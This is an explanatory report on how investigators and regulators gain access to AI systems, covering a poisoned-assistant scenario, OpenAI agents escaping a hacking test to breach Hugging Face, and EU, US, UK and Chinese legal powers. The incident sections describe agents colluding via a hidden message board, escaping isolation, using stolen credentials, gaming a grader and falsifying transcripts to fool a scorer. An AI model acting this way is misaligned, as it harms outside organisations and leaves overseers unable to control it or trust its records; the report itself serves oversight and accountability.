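*AI Forensics* illustrates the value of records with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the training data, corrupted a document that the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in a message to it. The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on payments. The paper adds that investigators should consider whether there was an attack at all, since a model can do harm while working as designed.

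The firm has what the paper calls grey-box access: it can read its own logs, the assistant's instructions, the documents the assistant consulted and the payment records, but it can't inspect the model. By replaying events, the firm finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the payment checks ran as configured. These findings give it medium confidence about what happened.

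The company that made the model has white-box access, which in this paper includes the training data. The company traces the behaviour to poisoned examples from the final round of training. The paper rates this finding as high confidence, but warns that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate and do not prove a cause.

The regulator starts with only the harmful outputs and whatever the company chooses to supply. The company has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, so the regulator builds a substitute model to study the pattern. It has low confidence in its conclusion because it can't tell whether the fault lay in the original model or in what people put into it.

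Investigators also have to collect evidence before it disappears. A model's working memory may last only for a single request. The full text that the model received, including any documents added automatically, is usually lost too unless somebody logged it. Logs last longer if the owner keeps them, which the law sometimes requires. Weights and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer. A regulator that arrives late has missed the short-lived evidence and may be unable to get the rest.

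The paper proposes "model version attestation", a verifiable record that links an output to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. With this record, a regulator would at least know whether it was examining the right model. Nobody has yet evaluated the proposed workflow on a set of real investigations.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Investigators at OpenAI had far more evidence in 2026, and their investigation shows how hard that evidence can be to use. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, could hack. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, each with its own task, in an environment meant to be isolated. Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

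Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

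#### What OpenAI's own records contained

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes earlier signs of trouble. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file. By late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they were not allowed to.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed some of the gaps they had used, and it resumed testing on 7 July.

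Some OpenAI staff knew about the problem, but the company reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. An outside auditor who read the June alert would have had good reason to ask what the agents were writing to one another.

OpenAI also reviewed its training records, which include the reasoning that models write out as they work. Across millions of past attempts at tasks, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the research model. In one run, models also tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

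In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it. The automatic grader gave it full credit, and training then made such behaviour more likely. A test of the finished model might have detected the cheating, but could not have shown when the behaviour began or what had rewarded it.

The review benefited from hindsight, because OpenAI now knew what sort of behaviour to look for. The same records had existed before the intrusion.

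#### The outside inquiry

OpenAI also invited researchers from two nonprofits to investigate: METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

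The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

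OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, although agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

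Within those limits, the investigators examined over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted. They also examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. About 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

#### How complete were the transcripts?

At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, so agents that had done something else were likely to be missing.

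To check whether transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

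For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and another six to a likely author.

A regulator could use the same method wherever two sets of records overlap. For example, a hospital's pager system should have an entry for every high score in the sepsis alert's log. The comparison would not reveal events that the owner had removed from both.

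Even the larger set was incomplete. The agents' workspaces sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcripts. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover all of them in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time. When they tested this method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

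#### Records that the agents had falsified

During the third visit the investigators also learned that agents had made at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, show a misleading command or result. METR's first search for deception had not found this.

The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. In one, a command that should have printed one word printed a different one. Agents had shared the technique on the message board, and their written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. The investigators found no sign of a larger deception but could not rule one out, because a more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

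OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It says that agents tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may be compatible, because a log can accurately store a false result. An auditor who trusted that log would still be misled about what the agent had done.

#### Using one suspect to investigate the others

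Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two under investigation and had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

The model wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model wrote that the first review might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

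The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand and concluded that, without AI, an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time available. A regulator in the same position could use a model from another company, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the regulator would still have to check the model's work.

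#### What the inquiry added

OpenAI's analysis treats the intrusion mainly as an attempt to find answers to the test. In METR's view, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks without doing it properly within hours of setting up their main message board, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Forlini (2026) compares the two reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and calls the attack "an elaborate cover up".

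The agents appear to have had mixed motives. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most had both motives. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The agents' motive affects how OpenAI can prevent cheating. OpenAI could hide the answers better if the agents only wanted answers, but if they wanted to disguise answers they already had, it also needs to protect the records it uses to detect cheating.

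The inquiry also searched all the transcripts and found that between three and six agents had briefly considered warning a human, but none had done so. Many agents had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The exact prompt that OpenAI gave the agents would help outsiders judge the cause, but OpenAI did not publish it, according to Forlini, and METR describes only the gist. METR says agents had to solve each task in a specified way and would fail if they used another. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve in that way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

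#### What OpenAI could remove

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. A private version of the report had over 100, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

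METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. To its credit, METR also discloses that its investigators knew a bad experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their findings, but readers cannot check what effect this pressure had.

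#### What the investigators lacked

The investigators could not query the research model, which had powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations. With access, they could have checked whether the model still cheated when it was given only solvable tasks, or when it had no message board.

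Shortly before this investigation began, METR had set out what a full one would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. Retraining a model without parts of its data would help show which parts caused the behaviour. All this could take weeks or months.

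At OpenAI, the investigators had nearly complete transcripts for the period and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The only public information about how the behaviour arose in training is OpenAI's account of its own records.

The inquiry took place under a private agreement between METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI, and no regulator led it. OpenAI set the dates and supplied all the transcripts and messages. The investigators could ask for more, and OpenAI often agreed, but they had no legal power to insist.

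## What access can regulators demand by law?

Unlike METR and Redwood Research, a regulator can demand a company's records if the law allows it. Laws differ in which stages of the pipeline a regulator can inspect, whether it can inspect unreleased models, and whether it can investigate kinds of failure that no rule describes.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some of the most detailed powers to demand access. It became law in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, such as large language models. National authorities are the main regulators of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants.

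### Demanding documents about general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

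Most providers must keep technical documentation that describes how they trained the model, what they designed it to optimise, and their main design choices and the reasons for them. The documentation must also describe where the data came from and how they cleaned it. An auditor can use it to question a choice before it causes harm.

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risks that the most capable models pose to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity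 breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission demand this documentation and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. That probably includes internal test results, training logs and staff messages, if they are relevant to a legal duty. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, even if its lawyers sent the answer.

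A regulator can use this power to look for failures it does not know about if it words the request broadly enough. For example, before the intrusion into Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI could have asked about the agents' improvised message board, but a request for every security alert raised during hacking tests would have covered the alert of 27 June. Article 91 does not mention interviews with staff or visits to offices, so the Commission depends on the company to search its own files properly.

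### When the AI Office may examine a model

Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, on two grounds. The AI Office can check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The words "in particular" imply that the AI Office does not have to wait for an alert.

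Neither ground requires evidence that the company has broken a rule, so the AI Office can examine a model without suspecting a violation. However, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and any request for access must state a purpose and give reasons. Before making that request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about internal tests and safeguards.

The legal ground the AI Office chooses affects which unlisted failures it can pursue. The definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover kinds of large-scale harm that nobody has named. If a chatbot occasionally gives dialysis patients the wrong dose, the harm may be too limited in scale to qualify. In that case, the AI Office would have to connect the failure to a duty the provider already has, such as keeping accurate documentation. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, a compliance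 check is the only ground available.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

### What access the Commission can require

The Act itself mentions access through programming interfaces (APIs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. A decision may require:

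- access through APIs;
- internal access at the company;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and for more. This would suit the AI Office's plans for embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period. This access also allows nearly all the techniques that Casper and colleagues classify as white-box. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, so it could not reasonably offer only an ordinary chat window to an evaluator who needs to control the prompt format.

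However, the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The Commission would find it hard to justify demanding a model's weights just to measure how often a chatbot refuses requests. An open-ended search is harder to square with this rule, because the evaluator can't say in advance which part of the model will matter. A broad aim, such as investigating the risk of losing control of a model, would make wider access easier to justify.

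The list does not include training data. The regulation requires access to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation, but a company could argue that the data is not an element of the finished model. The Commission would then have to ask for the data under Article 91. This gap could matter for failures such as secret loyalties, which training data can reveal even when questioning the model does not.

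The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

### Experts, secrets and time limits

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list compiled after such a call, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts between them in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably necessary because many of the people who know how to evaluate advanced models have worked with the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

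Experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security rules. If the case leads to formal proceedings, the accused company can see the documents that the Commission relies on, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally, only named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the accused company can see the complete file, and the Commission may require them to read it on its premises. A company that labels everything secret must justify the label by a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

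These rules weaken the argument that trade secrets prevent companies from opening their systems to a regulator. They help the public less, because people may never see the evidence behind a finding.

If a failure stays hidden for years, the time limit for imposing a fine may expire before anyone finds it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, even if no one discovers the conduct until later. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. A request for documents or access restarts the period, but the Commission normally has to finish within ten years.

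### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions from the European Commission. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data,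 how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Companies could answer those questions by describing their practices, without giving access to a model's weights. A company that did not reply would receive a second request before it could be fined. The safety questions could still uncover failures, because a company that has no good answer about monitoring may have found a gap it had not noticed.

By 9 October, the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems, dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The attacks included the Hugging Face intrusion and a Claude model gaining access to three outside organisations during Anthropic's tests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission made the requests because the AI Office considered the companies' voluntary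 disclosures insufficient.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the known incidents to failures that might go undetected in future.

Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (relayed by Stanciuc, 6 December 2026, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not yet used its power to examine either company's models over these incidents.

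The Commission also has new ways to hear about failures. Gao describes a public complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These may prove as useful as the power to inspect, since users and other outsiders often notice failures before regulators do. An open letter described by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

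### Are unreleased models covered?

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack could fall outside the AI Act because it had never gone on sale. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

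Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls it a structural gap that legislators wrote duties for a finished product, while the models that escaped were still in testing. In October, lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

There are at least two arguments that it does. One is that a company can put a model to work without selling it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. The Act's preamble supports this to some extent. It exempts a provider from the duties when the provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code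 for a company's commercial products might not qualify for this exemption, though a model that the company is only testing would be more likely to.

The other argument relies on models the company has already released. Their provider must assess systemic risks from development as well as from sale and use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If so, the Commission could enforce the company's existing duties without proving that the escaped model was on the market. This argument seems more promising for the Hugging Face case, but the Commission has not yet tested it in formal proceedings.

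The EU does not require companies to get approval before they launch a general-purpose model. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not state this, and the exemption for research suggests that it cannot. The implementing regulation lets the Commission stop a company from making a model available as an urgent interim measure, but only if the Commission has preliminary evidence that the company has already broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage.

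### High-risk systems

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. AI safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The national authorities that supervise these systems have different access from the AI Office. Under *Article 74* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers must give these authorities full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the authorities need them for their work.

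With this access, an inspector could find the missing ward and the billing-code labels behind the hospital's sepsis alert, without needing the model's weights.

An authority can obtain a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to check the system against the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 74 lists training data but does not mention weights, which are listed only for general-purpose models. The list for those models omits training data. An authority could argue that a high-risk system's weights are part of its documentation or code, but a company could dispute this.

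Many high-risk systems will contain someone else's general-purpose model. If a national authority can't get the information it needs about that model, *Article 75* (in the version before the 2026 amendments) lets it ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

The national authorities also have general powers under a 2019 EU regulation on product safety. Without waiting for a complaint or an accident, they can open investigations, make unannounced visits, buy products under a false identity and take them apart.

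#### Records and incident reports

Providers must build high-risk systems to automatically log events relevant to risks and to later monitoring. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

Six months is short compared with past investigations. NHTSA opened its inquiry into how Tesla's FSD performs in poor visibility 11 months after the fatal crash. Under a six-month rule, a company could lawfully have deleted the logs by then. The documentation would still exist, but it describes how the provider built the system, not what happened to a particular person.

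A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This helps protect against the situation in *AI Forensics*, where the company had already updated its model when the regulator arrived.

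Article 82 lets a national authority order a provider to deal with a system's risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even if the system complies with the Act. This is an unusually clear power to act on a failure that nobody listed in advance. It would cover a sepsis alert that passed every required test and then began to misread results from a new laboratory analyser.

The Act does not generally cover a high-risk system still in the laboratory, but this exemption ends when testing moves into real-world conditions. For systems on the list of high-risk uses, the Act lets authorities demand information about these tests and inspect them without notice.

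#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of the requirements these authorities would check do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to a sepsis alert that counts as a medical device. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that have to apply the rules. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

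An authority can demand source code only to check the postponed requirements, so the delay also leaves this power with little use until they apply. Existing laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection still give regulators other ways to get access.

Besides changing dates, the amendments simplify the documentation that smaller companies must keep, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. They also make the AI Office responsible for many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, so one regulator can examine both the system and the model.

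The Omnibus could also help companies find failures themselves. A company can't easily check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently if it isn't allowed to process data about ethnicity. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models.

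From December 2027, some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to the national authority. The authority can then see which risks a deployer considered and which it left out.

### Large online platforms

The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can demand data, require a company to explain how its recommendation algorithms work and how it tested them, interview people who agree to talk, and inspect offices. It can also order access to databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts to help.

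The Commission can order a company to preserve evidence before investigators know which evidence will matter. In January 2025, for example, it told X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of the year. It also asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces.

Independent researchers can also obtain data. Once a national regulator has vetted a project, a platform must normally supply the non-public data the project needs to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers do not have to allege a breach, so this route suits open-ended searches better than most. A separate rule covers public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

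The law covers a platform's recommendation system, advertising and moderation, but not a model the same company is developing for another purpose. Platforms must still assess the risks of new features before launch if those features are likely to have a critical impact, and the Commission can ask for these assessments. The risks include any actual or foreseeable harm to minors, public health, elections or fundamental rights, so the Commission could investigate TikTok's allegedly addictive design without a rule that specifically bans endless scrolling.

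### The United States

The United States has no general AI law, so regulators' access depends on the product. NHTSA can demand records about any vehicle defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, including kinds of defect that no one has described before. However, carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need NHTSA's approval to sell a new driver-assistance feature. NHTSA's crash-reporting order does cover automated vehicles that companies are still testing on public roads.

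Many medical devices, including some software, need review by the Food and Drug Administration before sale. The agency can examine the evidence that the maker submits and later inspect the company. But the legal definition of a device excludes some software that only advises doctors and lets them check the reasons for its advice. A hospital may therefore use a model that the agency has never reviewed.

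Other federal agencies can demand information from companies they don't suspect of breaking the law. Bank supervisors routinely examine banks and the models they use. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a general study of an industry. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer AI companions, including OpenAI and Meta, and asked how they test for harm to children before and after release.

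#### State laws on the most advanced models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the strictest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act, but it gives the state only summaries, with no general right to test the models or read the training records.

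Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers a fairly narrow list of events, including loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, with stolen credentials but no injuries, might qualify only if investigators had already established this kind of deception.

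New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and will create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Huxiu also describes an Illinois law that gives both development and release as reasons for regulation. In Huxiu's view, the main disclosure duties in such state laws still depend on release, and only internal risk assessments and annual outside audits indirectly cover the training process.

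The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed verifiers, outside bodies officially permitted to check developers' models. It has not passed, so it gives nobody access yet. Any version Congress passes will determine whether verifiers can examine training records and unreleased models, and whether they can look for dangers beyond a named list.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with the developers. The Information Commissioner's Office can demand information and carry out compulsory audits, but only where a system uses personal data. In an audit, the organisation must open its premises, show documents and equipment, and make staff available. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also gave the office powers to summon people to interviews and to require a report from an approved expert.

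The ICO can order an audit without suspecting a breach. It could have compelled companies to take part in its review of recruitment tools, but chose to work with those that agreed.

Data-protection law applies as soon as a company handles personal data, whether or not it releases a product. The ICO can therefore examine how a company collected and cleaned the data for an unreleased model. Because the law has a general requirement of fairness, the ICO can also pursue types of unfair treatment that are not listed in any specific rule. But it could do little about a model that misreads sensor data from a factory, or one that breaks into another company's computers without involving personal data.

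China requires more before launch. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Generative AI services of this kind also need a security assessment before they open to the public. Officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work.

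Much of the assessment in China checks for 31 listed risks, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and false information. A technical standard published in 2024 sets out the list. Assessors check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable, so a sample of 4,000 can pass with up to 160 unacceptable pieces. Officials can also use broad legal duties on security and content to pursue problems outside the list. The rules for generative AI do not cover research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China.

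### How the regimes compare

Under most of these laws, what regulators can demand depends mainly on whether a system has been released. Data-protection law applies to the processing of personal data whether or not the system has been released. California's law depends less on release than most because it also covers internal use. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Regime | Pipeline stages open to inspection | Unreleased models | Unlisted failures | Status |
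|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents from all stages; the model, code and weights | Disputed | Yes, if they pose a systemic risk or breach a duty | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data, documents and logs; code as a last resort | Only in real-world trials | Yes, even if the system complies | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
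| EU Digital Services Act | Algorithms, data, tests and use on large platforms | Risk assessments for major new features | Yes, within broad types of harm | In force |
| US vehicle safety law (NHTSA) | Development records, tests and use | Mainly vehicles on public roads | Yes, if they make a vehicle unsafe | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Yes, through summaries of internal use | Limited by its definitions | In force |
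| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Depends on its definitions | Limited by its definitions | Due to start in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Proposed |
| UK data-protection law (ICO) | All stages that use personal data | Yes | Yes, if they involve personal data | In force |
| China's filings and assessments | Training data, labelling, algorithms and tests | Before public launch, but not pure research | Partly; the assessment itself follows a list | In force |

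## What have government testers found in the most advanced models?

Two government bodies test advanced models by agreement with the companies: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both had been doing so for about two years or more when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. Neither is a regulator, so neither can make a company hand over a model, repair it or delay its release.

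### The terms of access

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes tests before and after release, for which developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reported.

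A presidential order in June 2026 created a 30-day window for government agencies to review the models most capable of hacking. Companies can decline the review, and the agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration declined to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

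The British government told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually be part of its approach, but it has not announced mandatory tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

AISI gets more access than an ordinary customer. Developers let it switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, so that it can measure what the model can do without them. In at least one investigation, AISI could also read everything the models wrote while reasoning.

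### Measuring how well a model can hack

AISI gives models capture-the-flag tasks, in which they must break into a system and retrieve hidden information. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

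AISI also ran Mythos Preview ten times on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first range could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had solved that range before.

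Scores like these also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. AISI cautions that tests run with little computing power can make a model look less capable than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

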